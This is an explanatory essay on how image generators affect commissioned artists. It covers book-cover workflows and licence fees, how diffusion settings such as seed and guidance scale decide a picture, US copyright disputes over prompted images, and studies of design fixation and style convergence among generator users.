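# Image generators and artists: control over the creative process and the loss of paid work

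## How commissioned images are made and paid for, and where image generators come in

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. Several reached the public in 2022 and have worried illustrators, photographers and designers ever since. Many of these artists live on commissions, which are paid orders for new images made to a client's brief. They fear that clients will use generated images instead of paying a person, and that artists who keep their clients will end up steering and correcting generated images rather than making their own. To judge these fears, one has to know how artists earned money and how much control they had over their work before the generators arrived. Book covers are a good example because publishers and illustrators have described the process in detail and many people take part in it.

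### A book cover from brief to licence

Publishers start planning a book cover before they involve an outside artist. Ramondo (2019), who wrote *The Ins and Outs of Cover Design* as executive creative director at Penguin's American publishing group, says that an editor introduces each new title at a weekly meeting of ten to thirty people from the editorial, marketing, publicity and art departments. The editor brings a summary sheet, the covers of comparable books and any wishes the author has. The art team then decides whether to make the cover in-house or hire a freelance illustrator, photographer, letterer or designer. Penguin's *How book covers are designed* (2021) describes much the same process in Britain. An art director divides the month's briefs among the staff designers, and if a book needs an illustrator, the designers bring some names, or a sketch of their intended direction, to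 the first covers meeting. Jacqui McDonough, an art director at Penguin Random House Children's, told Cheng in *The Cover* that the designer traditionally finds this illustrator outside the company.

The illustrator's part in a commission starts with the brief. In *The Book Cover*, Davies and Brazell (2018) warn newcomers that the art director is more likely to send them a written brief than the book itself. Illustrators Australia's *Commissioning guidelines* ask the client to state the medium, the number and size of the images, the deadline, and where and for how long it will use the images, since the use affects the fee. Davies and Brazell advise that, before drawing anything, illustrators discuss the fee, the rights the publisher wants, the delivery dates, and what the publisher owes if it cancels or rejects the work. The Association of Illustrators (AOI), the British trade body for illustrators,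 publishes a standard contract for agreeing such terms, the *Illustrator Commissioner Agreement*. It has a due date for each of three stages (roughs, amendments and final artwork), followed by the terms of the licence.

The illustrator has the most freedom at the next stage, sketching. Davies and Brazell suggest making several thumbnails, small quick drawings that each try out one idea, and including a "wild card" because the publisher may well pick it. The illustrator and the art editor develop one or more of these into roughs. Other people then choose among the roughs, and the marketing team has a large say. The illustration agency IllustrationX tells clients in its *Frequently asked questions* that the roughs are their opportunity to give further direction before the artist prepares the final artwork.

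Penguin's designers estimate that a cover goes to the covers meeting at least three times and sometimes twenty. Ramondo likes to show between four and ten concepts, and gets comments such as that the art is right but the lettering was better on another version. If the people at the meeting like none of them, the team starts again for the following week. Illustrators often have no part in the lettering, because staff designers usually add it once the rough is in.

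Authors see the cover late, and their power over it varies. Penguin's British art departments consult the author towards the end and make the final decision themselves. Ramondo's team gets approval from the author and the agent, then shows the cover to the sales force, whose reaction sometimes means starting over. Contracts may explain some of this difference. According to Literary Hub's *Secrets of the Designer*, many promise the author "meaningful consultation" on the jacket and some give a right of approval.

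Once the direction is settled, the illustrator makes the final artwork. Marketing can still ask for changes, but Davies and Brazell say these should stay within reasonable limits.

Creative control is the extent to which the person credited with an image makes the decisions that shape it and can carry them out. The illustrator of a book cover has never had full control. The publisher decides the audience, the format, which idea to use and often the subject. The illustrator decides which ideas to propose and how to draw the chosen one, including the pose, light, colour and line. Any loss of control to image generators has to be measured against this divided arrangement, because comparing it with an artist working alone would exaggerate the loss.

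Payment has two parts, a fee for making the image and a price for using it. The British Copyright Council's *Illustrations* explains that illustrators generally keep the copyright and license the client to reproduce the work for a defined purpose, period and territory. Under a work-for-hire agreement, the client owns the image outright and owes nothing further. In Creative Boom's *Top illustration agencies share their tips on negotiating contracts*, the co-founder of the agency Handsome Frank recalls a cover that a publisher licensed for a British hardback only. The book did well, and the illustrator earned further fees for the paperback, the audiobook and each of the American, German, Spanish and Polish markets. Clara Marcus of the Jacky Winter Group, another agency, suggests charging 150 to 200 per cent of the creation fee for a permanent worldwide licence in all media, and 250 to 400 per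 cent for a full transfer of copyright. On a creation fee of £1,000, the transfer would come to between £2,500 and £4,000. An illustrator who loses a cover commission may therefore also lose several years of small payments for later uses.

### Other ways visual artists earn

Some commissions involve fewer meetings. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes online marketplaces such as Upwork, where clients post short jobs, including graphic design, at a fixed or hourly price and freelancers bid for them. These jobs are attractive for economists to study because they have clear deliverables and leave detailed records.

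Stock images are made before a buyer looks for them. A photographer or illustrator places them with a library, which licenses them to any number of customers and pays the artist a royalty on each sale. AIGA's *Use of illustrations* (2024), a guide from the American professional association for design, says the fee for both stock and original work should depend on how the client uses the image and how exclusively. It also reports a common view among designers that stock is best when there are no other options. Clients who buy stock already accept pictures that weren't made for their purpose, so they would probably accept generated pictures more readily than clients who want a particular illustrator.

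Other artists are salaried employees. The staff designers at Vintage, a Penguin Random House division, each work on about 30 covers at different stages and have five months to produce a visual for each, according to Creative Lives in Progress' *How Penguin Random House's book covers are born*. Their pay does not depend on licences, and the employer normally owns what they make. If generators harm them, it will be through hiring, pay or the content of the job.

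A newer group of artists earns money directly from an audience. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, describe how this works on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users. Artists gather followers by posting pictures that anyone can view for free. They then sell some of those followers a monthly subscription to extra work, or take paid requests for specific pictures. Pixiv keeps 10 per cent of these sales, and outside services such as Patreon and Skeb also offer subscriptions and requests. All of this income depends on attention, which Kim and colleagues measure by the number of users who bookmark a post. These artists can lose income even if no client turns to a generator, because generated pictures can fill the pages where new followers would have found their work. Economists call this crowding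 out, meaning a fall in the human-made images that people offer or see because generated ones have entered the same market.

### What an image generator does and who can use it

The user types a prompt, such as a request for a red fox asleep in a library in the style of a woodcut, and the program returns one or more finished pictures, often within seconds. It can do this because its developers trained it on vast numbers of images and captions, many of them from the open web. Users seldom get what they want on the first try. Oppenlaender (2024), in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation*, compares the usual routine to a conversation in which the user types a prompt, looks at the result, adjusts the words and tries again. Newer programs also accept pictures as input and can change part of an image when asked.

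Using an image generator takes no training in drawing and little or no money. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*, OpenAI opened the basic version of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to everyone with a ChatGPT account, free or paid. OpenAI says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its users make 4 billion images a week. The editor, the marketing manager and the author can now all produce a plausible picture of the book cover they want before anyone contacts an illustrator.

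OpenAI presented the first DALL-E in January 2021, but the tools that alarmed artists, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, came out in 2022. Stable Diffusion's developers released it as open source, so other people could run it and build on it. Kim and colleagues date Midjourney's release to July 2022. Brookings puts Midjourney and DALL-E 2 in "early 2022", which is too early for Midjourney, and a few months can matter in research that compares artists' work before and after a launch. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator for anime and manga styles, built on Stable Diffusion, to its NovelAI service, with prices from $10 a month. NovelAI had a larger effect on anime and manga art than its fame elsewhere would suggest. By July 2025 Pixiv held about 360,000 posts with a NovelAI tag, against fewer than 12,000 each for DALL-E and Midjourney.

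On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT with its GPT-4o model. Images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli spread across social media, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million new users in one hour. Google released Nano Banana in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro on 20 November. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) highlighted the Pro version's clean lettering, long a weak point of image generators, and users' ability to edit an image without regenerating it from scratch. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in the spring of 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), the company set 12 May 2026 as the date for retiring DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, so some of the tools researchers first studied are no longer the ones clients use.

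The leading tools of late 2026 compete largely on editing. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November, promising that characters, products and brand details will stay consistent between edits. *Welcome to Niji 8!* (niji・journey, 2026) announced a new version of Niji, an anime-style relative of Midjourney, on 24 November, with a feature that places the same character in different scenes. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's model of 8 December adds editable layers and transparent backgrounds and is available to every adult user of the Gemini app. According to Kim and colleagues, the generators of 2022 suited single illustrations better than comics because they were poor at keeping a character the same across several pictures. A tool that can change a coat from blue to red without altering the rest of the picture is also much more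 useful in the revision rounds of a commission.

### Two separate fears

Oppenlaender lists as separate criticisms that image generators replace illustrators and designers and that they erode human creativity and expression. Loss of creative control is narrower than the second criticism but, as the book cover example shows, just as distinct from loss of work.

Suppose the art team asks a staff designer to generate the picture instead of hiring a freelance illustrator. The illustrator loses the fee and whatever she would have earned from the paperback and foreign editions. This is displacement, the loss of paid work because a buyer uses generated images instead of a person's. She has fewer covers to work on, but she keeps the same control over those she still gets, thinking up the ideas and drawing them as she always did.

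The publisher might instead hire the illustrator at her usual rate to redraw a generated image that people at the covers meeting already love, correcting the hands. She keeps the job and the fee but loses the thumbnail stage, when she used to make most of her decisions. People in the trade would call this repair work, meaning paid work correcting or redrawing generated images. If all her jobs became like this, she would be an operator, a worker who runs a system and selects and corrects its output without deciding what is made or how. Designers gave illustrators sketches long before 2022, but those left the illustrator to decide the light, colours and faces, and a finished-looking picture leaves her very little to decide.

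An illustrator can also lose both control and income, for instance if the publisher pays less for a correction than for a drawing. She loses neither if she generates a few pictures for her own use, throws them away and draws the cover herself. Measuring the two losses therefore takes different evidence. A count of commissions would miss the loss of control in the case of the redrawn hands. Surveying working illustrators about control would leave out the one whom nobody hired.

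Economists call an image generator a substitute for an illustrator's work if buyers order less of that work, or pay less for it, as the generator gets better or cheaper, and a complement if they order more or pay more. Brookings treats it as an open question in theory whether AI will be a substitute or a complement for workers in general. For covers, the answer depends on demand. A generator that halves the time an illustrator spends on roughs makes each cover cheaper to produce. Illustrators gain if publishers respond by commissioning many more covers, but they have fewer hours of work to share if publishers want the same number as before. Neither term describes how much control the illustrator has. An illustrator who corrects ten generated covers a month, where she used to draw three, may well earn more than she did, which would make the generator a complement to her work even though she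 now decides far less of each picture.

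## How much of an image a prompt decides

An illustrator who draws a book cover decides the pose, the light and the line, within the publisher's limits. Someone who types a description of the same cover into an image generator decides less, and how much less depends on how the program works and what the user can give it besides words.

### From noise to a finished picture

DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all work by diffusion, a method that starts with random noise, like the static on an old television, and removes it in stages until a picture remains. Developers train these programs by adding noise to millions of captioned pictures and having a neural network estimate the noise they added. The trained network produces new images by making the same kind of estimate for pure noise with no picture underneath.

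Stable Diffusion is the easiest to follow because its developers published the code. In the first version, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that reflect how people used those words in picture captions. It uses only about the first 75 words or word fragments. The seed, a whole number that the user can set or leave to chance, determines the starting noise. For a picture 512 pixels square, this noise is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four random numbers in each, or 16,384 in all.

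Next, the network estimates the noise in the grid, using the encoded prompt as a second input, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. It usually repeats these two steps 20 to 50 times. The early rounds settle the layout, such as where the large dark and light shapes fall, and the later ones add edges and texture. A decoder then expands the grid into pixels. In ordinary use, the user cannot make changes between the first round and the last.

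An image generator gives the same picture each time if the prompt, seed, settings and program version stay the same. With a new seed, the same prompt gives a new picture. *Patterns of Creativity* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2024) drew on a public log of about 1.8 million distinct prompts from October 2022, which stores the seed, number of rounds and guidance scale with each image.

The guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt pulls on each round. The network makes two estimates of the noise every time, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

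e = u + w × (c − u)

The program computes e = u + w(c − u), where u is the estimate with the empty prompt, c is the estimate with the user's prompt, w is the guidance scale, and e is the estimate the program then uses. The difference c − u is what the prompt contributes. At w = 0 the program ignores the prompt, at w = 1 it uses c unchanged, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's contribution. If u is 0.2 and c is 0.3 for one number in the grid, then at w = 7.5, a common setting, e is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, well above both estimates.

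Raising the guidance scale, w, makes images match the prompt more closely, but images from different seeds then look more alike, and very high values produce harsh contrast and garish colours. Lowering it brings back variety, but the image may then omit something in the prompt, such as the library in "a fox in a library". The setting only changes how strongly the prompt affects the image, so users can't use it to specify details they left out.

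Some newer generators are autoregressive, which means that they build a picture as a long sequence of small pieces instead of clearing a grid of noise. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 this way. Such a generator picks each piece partly at random from those likely to follow the prompt and the earlier pieces, so chance still decides much of what the prompt leaves open.

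### What twelve words leave open

The twelve-word prompt "A red fox asleep in a library at night, as a woodcut" specifies the animal, its colour, the setting, the time of day and the medium, but leaves most of the drawing undecided.

| Choice left open | Who makes it in a commission | What settles it if the user types only the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Pose: curled on a shelf, or sprawled across an open book | The illustrator offers several in thumbnails and the art team picks one | The seed, probably with a bias towards curled up, since that is how most pictures show sleeping foxes |
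| Light: a lamp, the moon, one side or both | The illustrator, mostly in the roughs | "Night" darkens the scene, common patterns in night pictures suggest a lamp or a moon, and the seed places it |
| Line: thick or fine, and how much solid black | The illustrator's hand | A blend of the training pictures whose captions mention woodcuts |
| Framing: close on the fox or the whole room, and where the title will go | The illustrator, within the publisher's format | The user may set the proportions of the page, and the seed does most of the rest |

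The last column contains two influences, the seed and what the network learned from its training pictures, which is the same whatever the seed. Twelve Midjourney pictures show the effects of both. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over a generated image, describes them as the results of one prompt, "celadon owl pitcher". All twelve show a green ceramic pitcher in the shape of an owl, but the form of the pitcher, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes vary. Midjourney tells users in its manual that "anything you leave out will be randomized", but this is only partly true, because much of what a user leaves out is filled in with whatever is most usual.

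Putting a detail in the prompt makes it more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it. The same filing describes four pictures from a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears. Several have high ears, one is missing an ear and at least one looks unhappy. Another prompt, for an elderly woman in a Star Trek spaceship, produced a woman who isn't elderly in a generic science-fiction setting. Midjourney also warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably put a cake in the picture. The Copyright Office picked these examples to win a case, and they come from versions several years old, so they exaggerate how often current tools miss a plain instruction. They still illustrate the difference between naming a thing and deciding how it looks, which remains even when a tool follows prompts more closely.

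Generating the whole picture again is a slow way to get every detail right. Suppose an artist cares about ten details of the fox picture, and each comes out right half the time, independently of the others. On average, one picture in 1,024 will have all ten right. Now suppose she can keep the details that are right and regenerate the wrong ones one at a time. The first picture gets about five details right, and each of the other five takes two more attempts on average, so she needs about eleven pictures in total. Real details are not independent, and a good prompt shifts the odds, but the difference between 1,024 and eleven explains why the finer controls matter so much more to an artist than a longer prompt does.

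### Controls that give choices back

The oldest of these controls is image-to-image. The user supplies a picture, such as a pencil rough, and the program adds some noise to it and starts from there instead of from noise alone. A strength setting determines how much noise it adds. The layout and the main areas of light and colour survive a little noise, but almost nothing survives a lot. The illustrator therefore regains control of the framing and much of the lighting, but one setting governs the whole picture. Enough noise to turn pencil into a convincing woodcut may be enough to move the fox's head as well. One of the seven designers interviewed for *What's Next?* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) routinely ran 10 to 20 experiments with text alone to find an idea, then switched to image-to-image with sketches and pieces of the earlier results.

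Inpainting regenerates only the area that the user masks, so the user can keep a picture of a sleeping fox and redo one paw. The new paw still depends on a prompt and a seed, and it may not match the light or the cut of the lines around it. Inpainting a small area also can't fix a wrong composition, because the mistake isn't confined to that area.

A third group of controls takes a shape as an extra input. ControlNet, which researchers at Stanford released in 2023, accepts an outline drawing, a map of distances from the camera or a stick figure that marks the joints of a body, and the generator fits its picture to that shape. This gives the artist back almost all control over pose and framing, though the stick figures work much better for people than for foxes. The artist does not regain control over weight, expression or the character of the line, and an outline detailed enough to fix those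 is nearly a finished drawing.

Style fine-tuning addresses the choice of line. The user trains the network further on a small set of pictures, often a few dozen or fewer, until it reproduces their style. An illustrator who does this with her own woodcuts no longer has to describe her line in words. However, she gets an average of work she has already made, and objects from the training pictures can carry over with the style, so that the same armchair keeps appearing beside the fox. She also needs a generator whose developer allows the training. Anyone else with copies of her woodcuts can do the same, which is one of the uses artists have tried to stop.

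Editing by conversation requires the least from the user, who types "make the coat red" and gets a revised version of the picture. The early results were poor. In *Prompting the E-Brushes*, Mei (2024) asked ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3 at the time, for a picture of an American man and then for a more American one. Mei had asked to change only that one quality, but the composition and the man's build, age and race changed too. With the editing features of the late 2026 releases, an artist can expect to change the coat and keep the face far more often than in 2024.

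Users who refine an image through conversation still have to put a visual wish into words. "Make the line more nervous" might mean thinner, more broken or less even. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026), a study at Google DeepMind, reports the same difficulty. One participant found it easy to specify how things in a scene related to each other but hard to get an imagined style into the picture. Another, a designer, felt that working only in language, without their own work as input, meant "yielding most creative styling choices to the model".

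Someone who uses all of these controls can make nearly every choice in the table herself. She can draw the outline, train the model on her own prints to get her style, and fix the details by masking one area at a time. This involves a good part of an illustrator's work and requires an illustrator's judgment. A marketing manager who uses the generator to save time is unlikely to do any of this, so the seed and the training data will determine the pose, light and line of the picture he accepts.

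### What users feel they control

A person's sense of agency, the feeling of causing and steering a result, may not match how much control they have. Wang and Pushkarna tried to strengthen this feeling by having users make their decisions before any image exists. They reasoned that a polished first image anchors people, who then edit it instead of pursuing what they had in mind.

Their tool takes a prompt and first shows the assumptions a language model would make to fill it out. In their example, a user asks for a cat hosting a party. The screen shows the cat with a solid border because the user named it, and a patio with a dashed border because the software added it. A setting controls how much the software may add, from nothing to a party table to a disco ball. The tool also asks questions with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button, and has separate controls for lighting,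 art style and camera angle. It generates nothing until the user is satisfied. For the sleeping fox, it would show the user most of the table's first column as a list of questions.

Eight people tried it. Each had a ten-minute demonstration, spent half an hour making whatever they liked in text, images and video, and then filled in a questionnaire with a scale from 1 (diminished) through 3 (no change) to 5 (augmented). The average ratings were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership (the feeling that the work is one's own) and 2.75 for authorship, which the researchers defined as willingness to claim public credit. Seven of the eight rated control and authorship.

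These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. All eight participants came from the researchers' institution, five worked in AI research or engineering, and none was a professional illustrator. There was no comparison group, and participants judged their usual tools from memory. The authorship score of 2.75 is too uncertain to call a drop. With seven answers and a standard deviation of 1.13, its standard error is about 0.43, so it is less than one standard error from 3. The agency score is more than three standard errors from 3, but people trying out their own institution's software may rate it generously. Wang and Pushkarna treat the results as exploratory.

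Six of the eight participants felt more control than with their usual tools and none felt less, but only three felt more authorship, while three felt the same and one felt less. One participant had started without an idea and thought the result would have felt more like their own work if the idea had come first. Another had chosen from the software's options at every step and by the end could not tell whether the picture was what they had originally wanted. Answering the software's good questions gave these users plenty of decisions, but the software chose the questions and options, whereas an illustrator who makes thumbnails comes up with her own.

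The seven designers interviewed by Tang and colleagues all relied on generators less for final delivery than at earlier stages. The more experienced ones used generated pictures as overall inspiration and preferred to design the details themselves, while those with three to five years in the field wanted the generator to get the details right. If this pattern holds more widely, the least experienced designers leave the most choices to the generator.

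### Whether a prompt makes its writer an author

Illustrators earn much of their money by licensing copyright, and U.S. law grants copyright only to works with a human author. The Copyright Office has therefore had to decide whether a person who writes prompts controls the picture enough to count as its author.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025 after the Office received more than 10,000 comments, concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control for copyright protection with the technology then generally available. One reason, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, was that generators do not follow instructions consistently. The Office also concluded that repeatedly revising a prompt does not help, comparing it in a passage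 quoted by the National Law Review to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over the process.

Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report* (2025) explains that the Office accepted that a fixed seed gives users partial control, but found this insufficient because nothing guarantees perfect consistency. This fits how image generators work, since a fixed seed preserves the starting noise, but a changed prompt turns that noise into a different image.

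Finer controls than a prompt can give a person a stronger claim to copyright. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* notes that the U.S. Copyright Office would register an output in which a person's own creative work, used as an input, remains perceptible. An illustrator whose drawn outline is visible in the finished picture would have a claim to the visible parts of that outline. The Office also accepts claims to a person's creative changes to a generated picture, or creative arrangement of several. It had already applied the rule on arrangement to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel by Kristina Kashtanova with Midjourney images. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) reports that in February 2023 the Office decided that copyright covered Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not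 the pictures themselves.

Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, criticizes the Office for categorically ruling out the possibility that prompting could amount to authorship. Mei also objects, arguing that the Office misunderstands both the software and its users. In Mei's view, the software is methodical and far from autonomous, and users adjust and refine in a way that an artist's clients do not. But Mei's own experiment with the American man, in which changing one quality produced a new composition and a new face, is about the best evidence for the Office's position. Mei takes it to mean that an elaborate picture must have needed a great deal of human control, though it could equally mean that the control has to come from somewhere other than the prompt.

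In 2022 Jason Allen won the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney, and that September he applied to the US Copyright Office to register it. He told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time, or about 2,500 in all. He picked one, had the program generate variations of it, chose among those, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the result. He refused to disclose the prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. The Office offered to register his own alterations if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. Allen declined, the Office issued its final refusal in September 2023, and a year later he sued in federal court in Colorado.

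Allen bases his argument on photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court recognised a photographer as the author of a portrait because he had posed the sitter and arranged the costume, light and shade. Courts have since protected photographs in which luck played a part. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) summarises Allen's complaint as a double standard in which AI users are held to a precision that nobody asks of photographers. He also cites a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the judges suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accident as his own.

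The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that the engraver's slip was still the engraver's own work, whereas Allen wants to adopt something he did not make. It compared him to a collector who gives an artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. Book cover design partly supports this comparison. An art team may reject a dozen roughs before approving one, but people in the trade do not consider the team the illustrator. The photographer in the 1884 case arranged the scene in front of him, but Allen has not yet shown that he shaped the dresses, the figures or the light in a comparable way.

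One part of the Office's argument is weaker. The Office maintains that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage Allen could only accept or reject a whole picture. That is a fair description of separate prompts, but by the Office's own account, the variations feature generates four new pictures close in style and composition to the chosen one. With that feature, Allen was keeping some of what he liked and trying again with the rest, though he could not specify which parts to keep.

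By May 2026 both sides had finished their written arguments and the court had not yet ruled. IP & Media Law Updates expected the decision to be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough for copyright. An earlier case, about a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler attributed entirely to his machine, left that question open. The appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The ruling on Allen's picture, even if clear, may not apply to the tools that clients now use. The Office noted in its filing that the case does not concern models from 2025 and later, which let people edit a picture in plain English.

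A second lawsuit, which Ankit Sahni filed in California in May 2026, starts from a stronger position because the image is based on his own photograph. Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had software render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, although it is hard to say exactly what he should disclaim. Courts in other countries may treat prompts differently. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright protected a picture a user had made with Stable Diffusion.

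Under the current American position, if a publisher uses only prompts to generate a cover picture of a sleeping fox, competitors may copy the picture, and no one holds a copyright in it to license for the paperback. If the publisher then hires an illustrator to redraw the fox's head, she can claim copyright in the head if her drawing is creative enough, but she would have to disclaim the rest.

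## What happens to ideas and skill when generated images come first

Illustrators make most of their decisions about a cover while sketching thumbnails, and people tend to use image generators at the same early stage. The 17 artists, designers and other users in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) used them mainly to explore and find first ideas. Critics expect three kinds of harm. A finished-looking picture may narrow the ideas that come after it, people who use the same few programs may end up with similar pictures, and artists who stop sketching may lose the skill or never learn it. Researchers have tested the narrowing and the similarity directly, but they still mostly infer the loss of skill from other kinds of work.

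### Fixation on the first picture

Design fixation is the tendency to stay close to an example or an early idea and overlook alternatives, usually without noticing. Researchers knew about it long before image generators existed. In Jansson and Smith's experiments, people who saw a sample solution produced about as many designs as people who did not, but their designs looked more like the sample.

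*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to an image generator. The researchers gave 60 people with some experience of visual design, many of them students, 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 countable features. Twenty people worked unaided, twenty could search Google Images and twenty could use Midjourney V4, the current version in May 2023. Two raters counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch.

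The researchers estimate that each sketch contained about 3.3 of the 14 features when people worked unaided, 4.6 when they used Google Images and 4.9 when they used Midjourney. Both tools very probably increased copying. The difference between the tools, about a third of a feature, is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the experiment is poor evidence that generated pictures lead to more copying than found ones. Illustrators collected reference pictures long before 2022 and ran much the same risk of copying them.

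The other results are weaker. The Midjourney group drew 92 sketches, or 4.6 each, the same as the average for the other two groups combined. The unaided group drew more and the Google group fewer. Once the researchers allowed for the time people spent sketching, Midjourney had no clear effect on the number of ideas. Its users had probably spent some of their drawing time writing prompts. They also covered somewhat fewer types of idea, with an 86 per cent probability that the effect was real. The drop in originality was tiny. On average, about eight of the other 59 participants drew the same type of idea as a sketch by someone working unaided, compared with about ten for a sketch by a Midjourney user.

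The prompts help explain the copying. They averaged three and a half words, and 52 of the 117 contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring". More than half mentioned a robot or a chatbot. Of Midjourney's 468 pictures, 206 showed humanoid robots much like the example. The more of the example's features a set of pictures had, the more the next sketch tended to have (a correlation of 0.56). One participant moved away from the robot by typing "goddess", then drew three similar women's faces that closely followed the pictures on the screen. The researchers call this fixation displacement. Another went through eight sets of pictures, starting with a dragon, and finished with an abstract figure that looked nothing like the robot.

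Critics often blame fixation on the polish of generated pictures. This argument comes from older design research, summarised in *Inkspire* (2025), in which detailed images caused more fixation than rough sketches. This experiment did not compare polished pictures with rough ones.

Later experiments have given students more practice or more time. In *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, Lin and Xie (2026) asked 41 second-year product design students to sketch chairs in three ten-minute sessions. The students worked unaided in one session, used the image search of the Chinese company Baidu in another, and used Doubao, a Chinese AI program that generates pictures, in the third. The order varied between students. Three design experts scored the sketches without knowing which method the students had used, and the students rated the methods.

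| Average across the 41 students | Unaided | Image search | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas sketched in ten minutes | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Variety, scored 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Originality, scored 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Ease of use, rated 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Number who preferred the method | 27 | 8 | 6 |

The differences in the number, variety and originality of ideas are large by the usual statistical standards, although the originality score with the generator was not reliably lower than the score without any aid. Unlike in the 2024 experiment, image search did no harm and probably helped. Lin and Xie suggest that searching makes people compare and combine what they find, whereas a generator's output is already combined. Inexperience may also have lowered the generator's scores, since 25 of the students had never used one for design ideas and they had only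 a five-minute lesson.

Yu-Ju Lin (2026), in *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, allowed more time and got mixed results. Thirty-two design students in Taiwan each spent an hour working unaided and an hour with ChatGPT-4o and Midjourney v6, developing a temple-inspired product for young people. Three experts scored the work from 1 to 5. With the AI tools, students scored higher on framing the problem (4.64 against 2.94) and on the breadth of their approaches (4.48 against 2.99). Unaided, they scored higher on innovation (4.66 against 3.40) and on turning ideas into workable proposals (4.22 against 3.67). The final concept sheets did not differ reliably. The framing scores may partly reflect ChatGPT's writing, because the experts read its text along with the students' notes. The experts could also often tell which work had involved AI.

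The models that researchers tested before 2025 were weaker than today's, and some studies published in 2026 still use old ones. Current tools follow instructions more closely, so people may spend less of their drawing time on prompting. But their pictures are also more polished, and if the older research on polish is right, that would increase fixation. None of these experiments used professional illustrators, and none lasted longer than an hour per method. The working situation they most resemble is an editor putting a generated picture in the brief. In the 2024 experiment, even the unaided group copied about three of the example robot's features, so an illustrator who never uses a generator could still fixate on a picture that her client made with one.

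One designer interviewed by Tang and colleagues uses image generators for urgent jobs but not for long projects, to avoid being influenced too much.

### Convergence of styles

Fixation affects one person's ideas on one project, while convergence occurs when many people's work becomes more alike because they use the same models.

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 4 million pictures by over 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site. They used tags such as "Midjourney" and posts in AI art groups to identify about 5,800 users who had adopted image generators. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing the change among adopters with the change over the same period among artists who had not adopted a generator, or had not yet done so.

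Adopters posted about 7 extra pictures in the month they started and 15 in the next. The gain then shrank, and Zhou and Lee put it at 25 per cent over time. The share of views that led to a favourite, the site's version of a like, also rose by 50 per cent, from about 2 in every 100 before adoption to about 3 by the sixth month.

To measure novelty, Zhou and Lee used one program to describe each picture's subject in words and another to record its visual features. They turned both into lists of numbers and calculated how far each picture was from those already on the site. A second picture of a fox asleep in a library would score low on content novelty, but could score high on visual novelty if the artist drew it differently.

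Artists who adopted image generators had lower average content novelty, meaning their subjects were less unusual. Their peak content novelty, the score of their most unusual work, rose slightly, at the edge of statistical significance. Their average and peak visual novelty both fell, so even their most visually unusual pictures became less unusual.

Peak novelty may rise because people make more pictures with generators, even if their ideas are no better. Suppose an artist posts 100 pictures a year and one in 50 is very unusual, so she has two very unusual pictures. If she posts 150 with a generator and one in 60 is very unusual, she has two or three, although each picture is less likely to be one of them.

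Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, studied 31,076 creators between August 2021 and December 2023. They treated each picture's subject as a point in space, drew the tightest boundary around all the points and counted the pictures at its corners as frontier works. When they limited AI adopters to the same number of pictures as similar non-adopters, adopters had 2.1 per cent fewer frontier works, but with their extra output included they had 2.2 per cent more. They call the lower rate a dilution effect and found no sign that working with AI improved people's ideas beyond letting them make more pictures. Artists who had explored widely before adopting AI hardly increased their output and seem to have kept their old rate of discovery.

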